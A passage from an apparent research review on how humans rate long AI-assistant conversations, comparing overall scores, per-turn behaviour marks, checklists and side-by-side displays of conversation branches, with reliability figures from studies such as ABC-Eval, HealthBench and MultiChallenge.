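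*Don't Forget Your ABC's* includes labels for contradictions in individual replies. Software that puts possible conflicts side by side could help raters find them. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), eight experienced editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with such a tool.

### Testing each step separately

No published study seems to have hidden a forgotten instruction in a long conversation with a current assistant and counted how many people notice it during ordinary rating. The trip-planning conversation could serve as a small version of that experiment. Half of the raters would read it with the church tower, and the other half would read a version in which the assistant suggests a viewpoint with a lift. Everyone would then answer the same questions in order, without going back to change an answer:

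1. How good was this conversation, and why?
2. Did the assistant break any of the user's instructions? If so, in which turn?
3. What did the user say about the father?
4. Here are the user's first message and the suggestion for the sunset. Do they conflict?

The first question measures how often raters report the problem unprompted. A rater who mentions the tower only in answer to the second may have noticed it earlier but thought it too minor to mention, or may have needed the prompt to go back and look. A rater who misses it in the second question too and can't answer the third forgot about the stairs or never read about them. A rater who remembers the stairs but recognizes the problem only in the fourth question failed to connect the two messages. One who still sees no conflict disagrees about what the instruction means. The raters who read the version with the lift would show how often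 people report a broken instruction when there isn't one.

Each person could take part only once. About 100 raters per version would be enough to estimate the share who notice the tower, give or take ten percentage points.

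## Is one overall rating less reliable than several separate ones?

People often agree better on several narrow questions than on one overall score, as the *DialFork* volunteers did about where a fault began. Separate ratings can also show which problems a rater noticed, which an overall score doesn't. But they take longer to collect, and someone has to decide what to ask and how to combine the answers.

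### Four forms of rating

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail. A holistic rating gives one overall score, an analytic rating scores several qualities separately, and an atomic criterion is a yes-or-no question about whether something is present. For conversations, it helps to divide the yes-or-no questions further, into those that raters answer again at every turn and those written for a particular conversation.

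| Form | What a rater might do with the trip-planning conversation |
|---|---|
| One overall score | Give it 4 out of 5 |
| Scores on fixed qualities | Give it 5 for tone, 4 for usefulness and 2 for consistency |
| Yes-or-no marks at each turn | Mark turn 6 as contradicting something the user said |
| A checklist for this conversation | Answer "no" to "Can the father reach every suggested place without stairs?" |

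Whether raters give one overall score or several separate ones, they still have to decide how many points to deduct for a mistake. Marking which behaviours occur at each turn avoids this decision, and because the definitions stay the same, researchers can compare how often different systems show each behaviour. With a checklist written for one conversation, the rater doesn't have to remember a detail such as the stairs, but only because the checklist's author has already read the conversation and noticed that the detail matters.

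### Marking sixteen behaviours

The most thorough comparison of the first three forms is *Don't Forget Your ABC's*. It used the 400 conversations that Finch and colleagues later gave to different groups of raters. The conversations were about 30 messages long and involved four chatbots from before ChatGPT. In the paper's own method, ABC-Eval, raters checked each of the chatbot's messages for 16 behaviours, such as ignoring the user, showing empathy or getting a fact wrong.

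A pilot had shown that people can't reliably watch for many behaviours at once. Students marked four to nine per task, complained about the load, and reached an alpha of only 0.18. In a second pilot, with one to four behaviours per task, alpha was 0.49. The second group included a larger share of graduate students, but among graduate students alone, alpha still rose from 0.39 to 0.50. Each pilot covered at most six conversations, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The main study divided the 16 behaviours into eight tasks.

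Its raters came from a pool of 125 experienced annotators on a commercial platform. For each task, they practised on three conversations that the researchers had prepared, and after each one they saw their mistakes with explanations. To continue, they could get at most one or two turns wrong in the third conversation, depending on the task. Few workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk passed this training, so untrained crowdworkers might not do as well with the same definitions.

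The pool also rated the conversations in three other ways. For each of eight qualities, including consistency and overall quality, they scored the whole conversation from 1 to 5, scored every chatbot message from 1 to 5, and chose the better of two conversations. A second person repeated the work on 100 conversations. Raters agreed more on most of the 16 behaviours than on most of the scores or choices.

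For each measure, the researchers then counted how many of the six possible pairs of chatbots differed significantly at the 5% level. They used 32 conversations per chatbot, or 32 side-by-side comparisons per pair. The table averages these counts over the behaviours or qualities.

| Method | Chatbot pairs told apart, out of six | Median minutes per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no behaviours at each turn | 3.31 | 25.6 for all 16, 15.2 for the final selection |
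| Scores at each turn | 3.25 | 19.9 |
| Scores for the whole conversation | 2.25 | 2.8 |
| Choice between two conversations | 0.75 | 4.4 |

On this measure, yes-or-no marks did barely better than scores given at each turn, so the advantage over whole-conversation scores seems to come from judging every turn. Ratings of overall quality fit this explanation, since a single score for the conversation separated one pair of chatbots, while the average of the turn scores separated four.

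The counts aren't strictly comparable, though, because each method needed a different significance test. The test for the behaviours compares proportions of messages and treats each message as independent. If the marks within a conversation had a correlation of 0.1, its 15 or so chatbot messages would carry only as much information as about six independent ones, and some of the differences might no longer be significant. The test for side-by-side choices doesn't account for how much better the winner was, and a chatbot had to win at least 23 of 32 comparisons for the difference to be significant.

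Results also varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. Self-contradiction separated five of the six pairs of chatbots, while consistency scores separated two, whether raters gave them at each turn or for the whole conversation. Contradicting the user, which ABC-Eval calls partner contradiction, separated only one pair. The four chatbots may have contradicted users about equally often, so this doesn't show that raters were bad at spotting it. A combined consistency score could obscure the difference in self-contradiction by mixing it with a behaviour that barely distinguished the chatbots.

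Judging the final selection of behaviours took more than five times as long as scoring whole conversations. The same budget could therefore pay for five people to score each conversation, and their average would be more reliable than one person's score. The study didn't compare methods at equal cost, but it suggests that whole-conversation scores may be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality. It recommends judging behaviours to find specific strengths and weaknesses. Those judgements showed, for example, that the chatbots ignored the user in about 10% of replies, which is more useful to a developer than an average score of 3.

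The behaviours also predicted users' ratings of their own conversations better than the other methods did. The eight whole-conversation scores mostly duplicated one another, possibly in part because one rater gave all eight in a single task, while the behaviours came from eight separate tasks. Giving each quality to a different rater might have made the whole-conversation scores more distinct without anyone having to mark turns.

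### When does averaging the answers help?

Suppose one rater scores a conversation on m criteria that all reflect the same underlying quality. Each score has signal variance s, which comes from real differences between conversations, and noise variance n. The errors on any two criteria have a correlation of r. As with the average of several raters, the signal variance stays at s. The noise variance of the average combines m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so it is

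[mn + m(m − 1)rn] / m² = n(1 + (m − 1)r) / m

and the reliability of the average is

s / (s + n(1 + (m − 1)r)/m)

The table uses s = 0.3 and n = 0.7, which gives a single criterion a reliability of 0.30.

| Correlation between errors | 1 criterion | 5 criteria | 20 criteria | Unlimited criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
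| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

A halo effect makes a rater's errors on different criteria correlate. If a rater liked the aquarium plan so much that they raised their scores for tone, usefulness and consistency, averaging the three scores would not remove the mistake. When the errors correlate at 0.8, five criteria reach a reliability of only 0.34 instead of 0.68, so the halo effect removes most of the gain from averaging. Müller and colleagues may have had this problem, because the 18 ratings they collected from each reader largely followed a single impression.

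Dividing the criteria among several people would help, because one rater's enthusiasm for the aquarium wouldn't affect another rater's score for consistency.

The formula also assumes that the criteria measure the same thing. If the true qualities correlate at only c, averaging also shrinks the signal, to s(1 + (m − 1)c)/m. With five criteria and c = 0.5, the average has a reliability of 0.56 if the errors are independent. If the errors correlate at 0.8, its reliability is 0.23, lower than for a single criterion. Averaging improves reliability only when the true qualities are more strongly correlated than the errors. For qualities that have little to do with each other, such as warmth and factual accuracy, separate scores are more informative anyway.

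### A total that beats most of its parts

A November 2026 scoring study seems to show the opposite of what ABC-Eval found. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) reports how well people agreed on 631 short written answers by German students of economics, medicine and related subjects. Two to five trained raters judged each answer on a list of mostly yes-or-no criteria. Across the eight tasks, alpha for the total score ranged from 0.57 to 0.75, and the total had a higher alpha than 66 of the 95 single criteria. In a task about nudging people to save energy, alpha was 0.04 for whether the student reached a clear conclusion but 0.65 for the total.

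Baumartz and colleagues conclude that the raters agreed more on a holistic assessment than on the details, but nobody gave a holistic score. The total is the average of the separate criteria, so its higher agreement is mainly an effect of averaging. In the nudging task, the six scored criteria that count towards the total have an average alpha of 0.31. If they all measured the same thing with independent errors, their average would have a reliability of about 0.73. The actual figure is 0.65, a little lower, as we would expect if the errors overlap somewhat or the criteria measure partly different things.

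One scoring rule may also have made the total more reliable. If a rater decided that a student had not seriously attempted the task, all the other criteria automatically got the lowest value, so raters who agreed on that decision gave identical totals.

The total was more reliable than 43 of 68 criteria in medicine, a smaller share than in economics, where it was more reliable than 23 of 27. Many of the medical criteria concern whether the answer mentions a particular diagnosis or treatment, and raters agreed on some of these almost perfectly. But a yes-or-no question can still be unclear, and agreement could vary widely even within one task. In a task about breathing problems on Mount Everest, alpha for the treatment criteria ranged from 0.08 to 0.97.

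To test whether people agree more on an overall rating or on the sum of separate ones, we need both kinds of rating from the same people. Such data exist for single replies. In the InfoBench dataset, three experts scored each of 250 replies from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about each part of the instruction. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) uses these ratings to study agreement between people and automatic judges, but researchers could also use them to compare the experts with one another.

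### Physicians using yes-or-no criteria

HealthBench, a 2025 test of AI replies in medical conversations, is the largest source of evidence on how well experts agree about yes-or-no criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applies HealthBench's checklists to Google's AI-generated search answers, with a median of 12 criteria per answer. Each criterion describes content that a good answer should include or avoid.

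In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians about whether a reply met a criterion. At least two physicians judged each of the 29,511 reply-criterion pairs, and they disagreed on 22.5% of them.

Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because 77% of all the answers were "met". If we treat the judgments as one pool, these figures imply a kappa of about 0.38. They also imply that when one physician said a reply failed a criterion, a second physician agreed only about half the time. HealthBench reports lower agreement between physicians, 55% to 75%, probably because its measure gives "met" and "not met" equal weight.

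These judgments cover only 34 criteria that HealthBench uses across many conversations. About 85% of the criteria in *Does the Citation Matter?* were written for a particular conversation, and the physicians' data don't show how well people agree on those. People might agree more on them, because a question about one patient's medicine can be more specific than a question about whether a reply seeks enough context.

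Differences in the physicians' strictness explain little of their disagreement. The physician who gave the answer accounts for 2.4% of the variance in the answers, and the criterion being judged accounts for 15.8%. The 2.4% doesn't measure how reliable the physicians are. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% as noise, but their model has no term for the individual reply, so the remainder includes real differences between replies that both physicians noticed. The disagreement rate implies that these differences make up roughly 23 of the 81.8 percentage points.

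Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or contained ambiguous wording, compared with 13.4% when the only uncertainty was medical and 13.2% when there was none. Some disagreements would therefore probably remain however the criteria were rewritten, because new criteria can't supply information missing from the conversation. However, the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so it is unknown how much of the rest comes from individual physicians judging inconsistently.

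A later Chinese benchmark, *ClinConsensus* (2026), had two groups of physicians judge 5,750 replies on up to 30 criteria each. It describes their agreement as "substantial but non-uniform". Many of the replies that were hard to judge were broadly plausible but only implied something, such as when the patient should seek emergency care. Physicians had to decide whether implying it was enough, because the yes-or-no format didn't allow a partial answer.

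### One question per conversation

A checklist can also have just one item. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tested six AI models from 2024 on 273 conversations averaging five turns and about 1,200 words. Each conversation ends with a request that a model can easily get wrong. In one, the user mentions early on that his girlfriend has a nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes. The only item on the checklist for this conversation is whether any of the recipes contain nuts.

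A rater can answer a question like "Does the recipe avoid nuts?" from the last reply alone, without having read about the allergy, but the answer then depends heavily on whoever wrote the question. A recipe that avoided nuts but gave a dangerous cooking temperature would still pass. Writing and checking the examples was also slow, taking people an average of 74 minutes per example when they started from a machine-written draft and 154 minutes from scratch.

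*MultiChallenge* is often useful as evidence about automatic judges, but it provides little evidence about agreement between people. Human raters assessed the replies and two layers of reviewers checked their work, but the main results don't compare independent raters with one another. The widely quoted 94% is how often an automatic judge matched the human verdict when given the yes-or-no question. Automatic judges given the whole conversation and general criteria matched it only 37% of the time. About three quarters of the replies failed, so a judge that marked every reply as a failure would have matched the human verdict about twice as often.

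Newer tests ask more questions about each conversation. For *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a version of *MultiChallenge* with spoken conversations, people write several yes-or-no criteria for the final reply. *Prosa* (2026) uses 1,000 real chats in Brazilian Portuguese and has a language model write the criteria, with an average of 12.9 per conversation. Using a model makes long checklists practical, but its criteria may omit the same faults that the raters overlook.

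Most of the evidence that checklists improve reliability also comes from automatic evaluators. In *RubricsTree* (2026), a test of AI health assistants, an automatic evaluator's agreement with six experts rose from a kappa of 0.43 to 0.79 when it used yes-or-no criteria instead of general principles. Human raters might gain less, because they may already understand the general principles in a similar way.

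### Counting what a therapist does

Psychotherapy researchers have compared overall scores with counts of behaviours for decades. For example, the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code is widely used to score motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that tries to strengthen a client's own reasons for changing. Raters listen to about 20 minutes of a session, score broad qualities such as empathy from 1 to 5, and count behaviours such as questions and reflections (the therapist's restatements of what the client has said).

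In 2005 Theresa Moyers and colleagues published an early study of the code's reliability. Raters agreed much better on the number of open and closed questions than on empathy, but not much better on the number of complex reflections, which add meaning to the client's words. Counting helps most when raters can recognize the behaviour from its form. Identifying a complex reflection takes interpretation, much as rating empathy does.

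Agreement on a count can also be misleading, because two raters may each count ten reflections but be counting different statements. Researchers who need to know where in a conversation something happened should therefore check agreement on individual statements as well as on totals.

Even perfectly reliable counts can miss what matters. A therapist could restate everything the client says and still show no understanding, just as a chatbot could apologize in every message without solving the problem. It therefore makes sense to collect both counts and overall ratings. An older system for the same style of counselling, the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code, has raters listen to the session without interruption and give the overall scores first, then listen again to count behaviours. For transcripts, this order would keep the list of behaviours from influencing the first impression. That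 impression could still influence the counts, so it might be better to have someone else do the counting.

### Faults that no criterion covers

A rater with a checklist may overlook anything that isn't on it. Suppose the checklist for the trip covers stairs, opening hours, transport and tone. If the assistant forgot to plan the third day, the conversation could still pass every item. Missing content is especially easy to overlook because the transcript has no sentence for the rater to mark.

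Automatic judges have shown a version of this problem. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026), language models compared answers with a complete reference answer. Some judges split the answer into claims and checked each one, while others assessed the answer as a whole. On one dataset, where half of the answers were incomplete, splitting the answer made the judges 7 to 16 percentage points less accurate. Every claim in an incomplete answer can be true, so checking only those claims can miss what the answer leaves out. Judges that instead split the reference answer and checked whether each part appeared in the answer being judged did best. The same logic applies to people, although this study is not evidence about them. For the trip, a project could list what the user asked for and have raters check whether the assistant provided each item.

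An overall score can reveal gaps in the checklist. If raters repeatedly give low scores to conversations that pass every item, the checklist probably lacks something they care about, and their comments may show what it is. Such conversations would be hard to find if the project collected only checklists.

Clearer criteria don't guarantee better judgments either. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) rewrote the criteria on which five automatic judges disagreed most. For news summaries, this raised the judges' agreement with one another (alpha) by 0.07 but did not detectably change their agreement with human experts. Simply listing sub-criteria slightly lowered the judges' agreement with one another. Similarly, the rules of Lee and colleagues' groups of raters mainly improved agreement within each group.

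### How much should each criterion count?

Combining separate answers into one score requires a rule. Suppose raters check whether the trip plan covers all three days, gives correct facts, has a friendly tone, suggests interesting places and avoids stairs. The plan passes every check except the last.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| All five criteria count equally | 80% |
| Ten points for avoiding stairs, two for each of the others | 44% |
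| The plan must pass every criterion | Fail |

The raters' answers are the same in every row, so even perfect agreement among them wouldn't show which result is right. HealthBench makes its weights explicit by assigning each criterion between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for content a reply should avoid, but someone still has to choose those weights.

Unequal weights can also lower reliability, because errors on the most heavily weighted criterion cancel out less. In the second row, the five criteria average out independent errors only as well as 2.8 equally weighted ones would. With the values from the earlier example, reliability would fall from 0.68 to 0.54. This may be worth accepting if the stairs matter most, and it makes sense to have extra raters check that item.

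Requiring a pass on every criterion is stricter still. If a conversation deserves to pass all 12 items on a checklist, and a rater judges each item correctly 95% of the time with independent errors, the conversation has a 54% chance of passing. This rule suits short lists of serious faults better than long lists of desirable qualities.

Huynh and colleagues compare essays without choosing weights for the criteria. One essay counts as better only if it scores at least as well on every criterion and higher on at least one. By this rule, neither version of the trip would win if one had the church tower and the other had a bad plan for the rainy day. People often most want an answer in such cases, but the method doesn't give one.

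Researchers can also estimate weights from how well each criterion predicts users' ratings. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, errors of common sense were among the strongest predictors, while the chatbots' use of knowledge predicted quality poorly. This is a sensible way to learn what pleases users, but it would give little weight to faults they don't notice, such as the stairs in the church tower. If a project publishes the answers for each criterion along with the total, readers who care about accessibility can apply their own weights.

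## How should two conversations be shown for comparison?

Developers can avoid choosing weights for separate criteria by asking raters which of two conversations is better, because each rater then weighs the criteria. But their choice can depend on where the conversations came from and on what is easy to see on the screen.

### Separate conversations and branches

Suppose a developer wants to compare two assistants on trip planning. Two people could each plan a trip with a different assistant. These conversations are independent, so they share no text and may be about different places, such as a hilly city and a beach. Alternatively, the developer could stop the trip-planning conversation after turn 5 and let each assistant continue from there. This gives two branches that are identical up to the divergence point. In turn 6, one assistant recommends the church tower and the other recommends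 a viewpoint with a lift.

Chance affects the result more when the two conversations are independent. Suppose the quality of each assistant's conversations is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the better assistant's average is 0.5 higher. The difference in quality between one conversation from each has a standard deviation of √2 (about 1.41), so the better assistant produces the better conversation in only 64% of pairs, and even a perfect rater would prefer the weaker assistant's conversation in the other 36%.

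If two conversations branch from the same opening with the same user, their quality will tend to be correlated. If the correlation is ρ and each conversation's quality has a standard deviation of 1, the difference in quality has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − ρ)). Assuming quality is normally distributed, an assistant that is better by 0.5 on average then wins 69% of pairs if ρ is 0.5, and 87% if ρ is 0.9. So branched conversations should need fewer judgments to show which assistant is better.

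However, branches test only how each assistant continues an opening it may not have written. An assistant that would have asked in turn 2 how far the father can walk never gets the chance. The branches also become less comparable as they go on, because the user may react differently to the tower and to the lift.

### What a screen can do with each kind

| Display | Two independent conversations | Two branches |
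|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side columns | Possible, but neighbouring turns may have nothing to do with each other | Possible, but the opening appears twice |
| Aligned turns | Only by topic or stage of the task | Exact until the split, then only by topic or stage |
| Folded opening | Nothing to fold | The shared turns appear once, or only when the rater opens them |
| Marked differences | Nearly every word would be marked | The first marked word shows where the branches split |

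Folding the shared opening can save a lot of reading. If two 60-turn branches share their first 40 turns, plain columns contain 120 turns. Showing the opening once leaves 80, and hiding it leaves 40. But in the trip-planning conversation, hiding the opening would also hide the father's trouble with stairs, so the church tower would again look like a good suggestion.

Software can try to line up independent conversations by the stages of a task. *InconLens* (2026) does this for repeated runs by a team of AI agents. A language model suggests milestones, such as reading a file or finding a share price, and the developer edits the list. The display then shows which runs reached each milestone and lines up the actions in between. One expert used it to find that in some runs the agents kept searching websites without success, while in others they got further by writing a script to fetch the data.

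Five experts tried the system and liked it, including one who had previously spent hours comparing logs line by line. But the evaluation did not measure whether they found more faults than they would have with ordinary logs. The method also works less well when runs take very different routes, because broad milestones miss important details and narrow ones may not occur in every run.

*What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) aligns pairs of runs by coding agents action by action and labels each block of actions that has no match in the other run or comes in a different order. A similar display for conversations could show, for example, that both assistants covered museums and restaurants but only one covered transport.

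Some evidence from translation suggests that a side-by-side display saves time. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), annotators rated each translation faster when they saw two versions together than when they saw one. Adding a third or fourth version didn't make them faster, but disagreement was lowest with three. Translations of the same text are easy to compare because each sentence has a counterpart. The benefit could be much smaller for two conversations that each fill several screens.

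### Choosing replies or comparing transcripts

Smith and colleagues, whose regression hinted at a recency effect, compared five ways of rating the same chatbots. In all five, the conversations had six messages per speaker. The crowdworkers did one of the following:

- chatted and chose between two possible replies each time, one from each bot, with the chat continuing from the chosen reply
- compared two finished chats between a person and a bot
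- compared two finished chats in which each bot had talked to itself
- chatted with one bot and marked each of its replies
- gave that bot a score from 1 to 5 at the end.

They answered three questions, about which bot they would prefer in a long conversation, which sounded more human and which was more interesting. (People rating one bot answered similar questions about that bot alone.)

Every comparison included the version of BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters, which the researchers expected to win. In the length comparison, its opponent was the same model without the 20-token minimum for replies. In the size comparison, the opponent had only 90 million parameters. In the fine-tuning comparison, the opponent was an equally large model trained on Reddit posts, with no further training on dialogue.

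The table gives the range of the larger BlenderBot's win rates across the three questions. For the methods with only one bot, the researchers calculated how often the larger BlenderBot would outscore its opponent.

| Method | Length | Size | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing each reply while chatting | 74–84% | 49–55% | 85–93% |
| Comparing finished human–bot chats | 77–85% | 56–61% | 54–70% |
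| Comparing finished bot–bot chats | 73–83% | 55–57% | 61–66% |
| Marking one bot's replies | 52–60% | 52–59% | 60–64% |
| Scoring one bot at the end | 58–65% | 60–66% | 70–73% |

The biggest gap is in the fine-tuning comparison. BlenderBot won 93% of conversations on sounding more human when people chose reply by reply, but only 54% when other people compared finished human–bot chats.

The researchers' method of counting wins makes the reply-by-reply figures look more impressive. They ignored the first reply and counted the bot that won more of the other five as the winner of the conversation. BlenderBot won 75% to 84% of the individual choices. A bot with an 82% chance of winning each of five independent choices would win the majority 96% of the time. But people who read whole transcripts also saw several replies from each bot, and they didn't seem to combine that evidence nearly as well.

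Smith and colleagues suggest that the Reddit model's replies often made little sense in context, which is obvious to someone waiting for an answer to their own message but might escape a reader who took no part in the chat. The end-of-chat scores fit this explanation, because people who had talked to only one bot separated the two models at least as well as readers who could see transcripts from both.

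However, the methods differed in other ways. In the reply-by-reply chats, both replies answered the same message, so a nonsensical one appeared right next to a sensible one, while the finished human–bot chats were independent conversations. Each reply-by-reply chat also continued from the chosen reply, and BlenderBot ended up writing about four-fifths of the bot messages. As a result, the Reddit model rarely had to continue from its own nonsense, and any tendency to repeat itself would have been harder to see. The study can't show how much each difference contributed.

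When the bots differed in reply length, comparing whole transcripts worked about as well as comparing single replies, and both worked much better than rating one bot at a time. Smith and colleagues think the difference in length was easier to see when the bots' messages were side by side.

But a higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate method, because the study had no independent measure of which bot was better. It seems safe to assume that sensible replies are better than nonsense, but it is less clear that a chatbot improves when a rule forces it to write more. Some people who chose the longer replies used words such as "detailed", while others praised the shorter ones as "simple" or "direct". If raters favour longer replies mainly because the screen makes length conspicuous, part of the measured preference comes from the display.

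No method did well in the size comparison, though end-of-chat scores had a slight lead. The reply-by-reply results came from only about 40 conversations per question on average, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. Smith and colleagues found no method that was best overall, and they warn that three pairs of models are too few to support a general rule. Their chats were also short, so they provide little evidence about how to display conversations of 50 or 100 turns.

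Side-by-side comparison gave steadier results. The win rate from bot–bot chats had a standard deviation of 6 to 9 percentage points between 45-minute blocks of rating work, compared with 14 to 16 for end-of-chat scores. Ratings of single bots also varied a lot from day to day, whereas a rater who sees two bots at once applies the same standard to both.

### Comparing two versions of one turn

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested whether people notice a change to a single turn when everything before it is the same. The benchmark tests AI agents that use software tools, with a language model playing the user. This model checks its draft messages for problems, such as ignoring what the assistant just said, and rewrites the ones it flags.

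The researchers picked 120 rewritten messages at random. For each, an annotator saw the conversation so far and then both versions, in random order and without labels, and had to choose the better one. Annotators preferred the rewritten version in 76 cases, or 63% (95% confidence interval 54% to 72%). The result depended on what the checker had reported:

| Problem reported in the draft | Revision preferred |
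|---|---|
| Ignored the context | 26 of 34 |
| Did not move the task forward | 34 of 45 |
| Formulaic phrasing and nothing else | 27 of 47 |
| Too wordy | 5 of 19 |

People therefore usually preferred the revision when it fixed a real problem, but not reliably when it only changed the style. When the model shortened a message for being too wordy, they mostly preferred the original, possibly because the revision had lost something useful. (A message can appear in more than one row.)

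This is encouraging for displays that focus on one changed turn. However, the turns here were the simulated user's, and an assistant's mistakes may be harder to judge. The annotators also had a fixed list of priorities, starting with whether the message fitted what the assistant had provided. Without that list, they might have paid more attention to style.

They also didn't see how the conversation continued, and nobody asked people to compare whole conversations. An automatic judge gave whole conversations nearly the same average score with and without the rewriting step (0.871 and 0.862), so an improvement that is clear in one turn may make little difference to a conversation.

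### Showing only the disagreements

The closest test of isolating the differences comes from video games. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) asked 74 people to pick the better of two AI agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. The better agent was the one with the higher average score.

In half of the conditions, people watched a separate video of important moments for each agent. In the other half, they watched clips of moments when the two agents would have moved differently. To find these moments, a program let one agent play and checked at every step what the other would do. Whenever their moves differed, the second agent played on from the same position for a few steps. The clips showed both agents on the same screen and included the moves before and after they diverged.

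People who saw the agents' disagreements picked the better agent significantly more often, for all three pairs, than people who saw separate videos. Some people who saw separate videos thought the strongest agent was indecisive because one clip showed it hopping back and forth between logs. But people who saw the disagreements were no more confident in their choices, so a project shouldn't choose a display by asking raters how sure they feel.

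The program also had to decide which disagreements to show. It ranked them by

Importance = |V(where the first agent ends up) − V(where the second agent ends up)|

where V adds together both agents' estimates of how good a position is. If two driving agents overtake a car on different sides and end up in equally good positions, the disagreement ranks low even though the moves look different. By the same logic, recommending a different café in the trip-planning conversation would matter little, while recommending a tower with stairs would matter a lot.

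This result doesn't settle the question for conversations. The two conditions differed both in which moments people saw and in whether both agents appeared together, so either difference could explain the improvement. A second experiment, with 45 people and driving agents, had mixed results. Conversations also have no ready-made equivalent of V. A reward model could estimate it, but raters would then not see any difference that the model wrongly scored as unimportant.

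### What a focus on the split can hide or reveal

If raters see only the turn where two branches split, they can't judge its consequences, such as whether a clarifying question led to a better answer later. Continuing both branches, as Amitai and Amir did, partly solves this. But the later turns also depend on the user, and an impatient reaction in one branch could make a reasonable question look like a mistake.

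Small differences can also get too much attention when people compare single replies. In the size comparison by Smith and colleagues, people preferred the smaller model's first reply in 69% to 74% of cases, even though the larger model did at least as well over the rest of the conversation on most measures. The researchers think this was because the smaller model more often began with "Hi" or "Hello". A greeting may be the only notable difference between two opening replies, but it would hardly matter to someone comparing whole conversations.

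In 46 pairs in *ToolTurns*, only one version began by acknowledging the assistant's previous message, and annotators chose that version in 41 of them. Gholami and colleagues argue that the acknowledgment was often the repair itself, because the original message had ignored the assistant. That is plausible, but raters could also learn to look for polite openings instead of reading the rest.

Software that marks every changed word can even direct raters to the wrong place. When Burdisso and colleagues reran a conversation to create a faulty branch, the opening was sometimes slightly reworded, although they had fixed the random seed. A rater who saw these changes marked might stop at a harmless one in turn 3 and never reach the fault in turn 9. One remedy is to define which differences matter. *SWE-Trail* (2026) has a language model compare a successful and a failed run by coding agents, and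 tells it to ignore changes in wording and harmless changes in order. The model looks for the earliest lasting difference relevant to the outcome, such as a new theory about the cause of a bug, and can answer that there isn't one.

The point where two versions split can also reveal the answer. If Burdisso and colleagues had shown raters several faulty versions of one conversation together, the raters could have ranked them by the length of the shared opening, since the version that stayed identical for longest had the least time to go wrong. With one faulty and one clean version, the first difference would have shown exactly where the fault began. In both cases, raters would have answered correctly without understanding the prescribed steps. The researchers therefore showed each rater at most one version of any conversation and compared the separate scores.

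*RankJudge* avoids branches for a similar reason. Its two conversations draw on the same document, but a language model writes them separately and puts a flaw in one turn of one conversation. The better conversation contains a comparable challenge that the assistant handles well. For example, if the flaw is an invented answer, the user in both conversations asks something the document doesn't cover. A judge therefore can't succeed just by finding the only changed passage or the only difficult question.

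But the benchmark doesn't show how well people can compare such pairs, because nobody had to choose the better conversation without knowing the intended answer. Its developers checked 120 pairs with the flawed turn already open and tagged, and they could also see the verdicts of 21 automatic judges. This was a reasonable way to find bad labels, and they found problems with the labels of 17 pairs, such as a second flaw. Each person checked different pairs, so agreement between them can't be measured.

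These giveaways matter most when researchers plant a fault and want to know whether raters can find it. If a developer is comparing how two assistants continue the same conversation, where they split doesn't reveal which continuation is better, so there is less reason to hide it.

### Testing the display itself

No published experiment seems to have tested whether highlighting or isolating the turns where two conversations diverge helps people choose the better one. Such an experiment could use branched conversations of about 40 turns that split somewhere in the middle. Each rater would use one of four displays:

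1. both branches in full, in plain columns
2. columns with the shared opening folded, which the rater can open
3. the same columns with the differences marked
4. only the first turn that differs in each branch.

The pairs should differ in several ways, because each display could make some differences easier to judge and others harder. One branch might contain a wrong sum, which marking should make easier to find. Another might break an instruction from the opening, and raters could miss this if they leave the opening folded. In a third kind of pair, one assistant asks a question that looks unnecessary but leads to a better plan, and raters who see only the first different turn would probably choose the wrong branch. Some pairs should differ only in wording, with "no difference that matters" as a possible answer, to show how often a display leads raters to pick a winner when neither branch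 is better.

Raters should also name the turn that decided their choice, since they could pick the right branch for an irrelevant reason, such as a nicer greeting. In half of the pairs, a harmless rewording should come before the important difference, so that the first marked change isn't always the answer. Researchers should generate both continuations afresh and match their lengths, because raters could learn to use length as a clue. In the study by Burdisso and colleagues, the faulty conversations were longer on average than the clean ones.

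An extra group of raters could judge each pair of conversations twice. *SWE-Trail* has a useful procedure for the first judgment, though its judge is a language model. It finds the point where two runs split, then shows the model only what came before and the next action in each run, labelled A and B, with the results hidden. Human raters could choose between the two turns in the same way, then read the rest of both branches and choose again. The share who change their minds would show how much leaving out the later turns affects people's choices. Since people may stick to their first answer, the researchers should compare this group's final choices with those of raters who saw everything at once.

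If 70% of raters choose correctly with plain columns, the experiment would need about 290 independent judgments per display to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 80%. To test whether a display's effect depends on how the conversations differ, it would need that many for each kind of difference. This would apply, for example, to showing that folding the opening lowers accuracy only when the assistant has forgotten an instruction.

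## Do summaries, highlights and machine-drafted labels help raters?

Even with a well-designed screen, a rater may lack the time or knowledge to judge a conversation. For *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, two researchers read samples of real ChatGPT conversations and found users debugging complex code, switching between languages and assuming deep knowledge of pop culture. The researchers concluded that a thorough review of one transcript is "often feasible only with AI assistance", and had two language models do the labelling under their supervision. They based this conclusion on experience and didn't measure how well people judge with and without help. It also leaves open what kind of help to give.

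### From a search box to a finished draft

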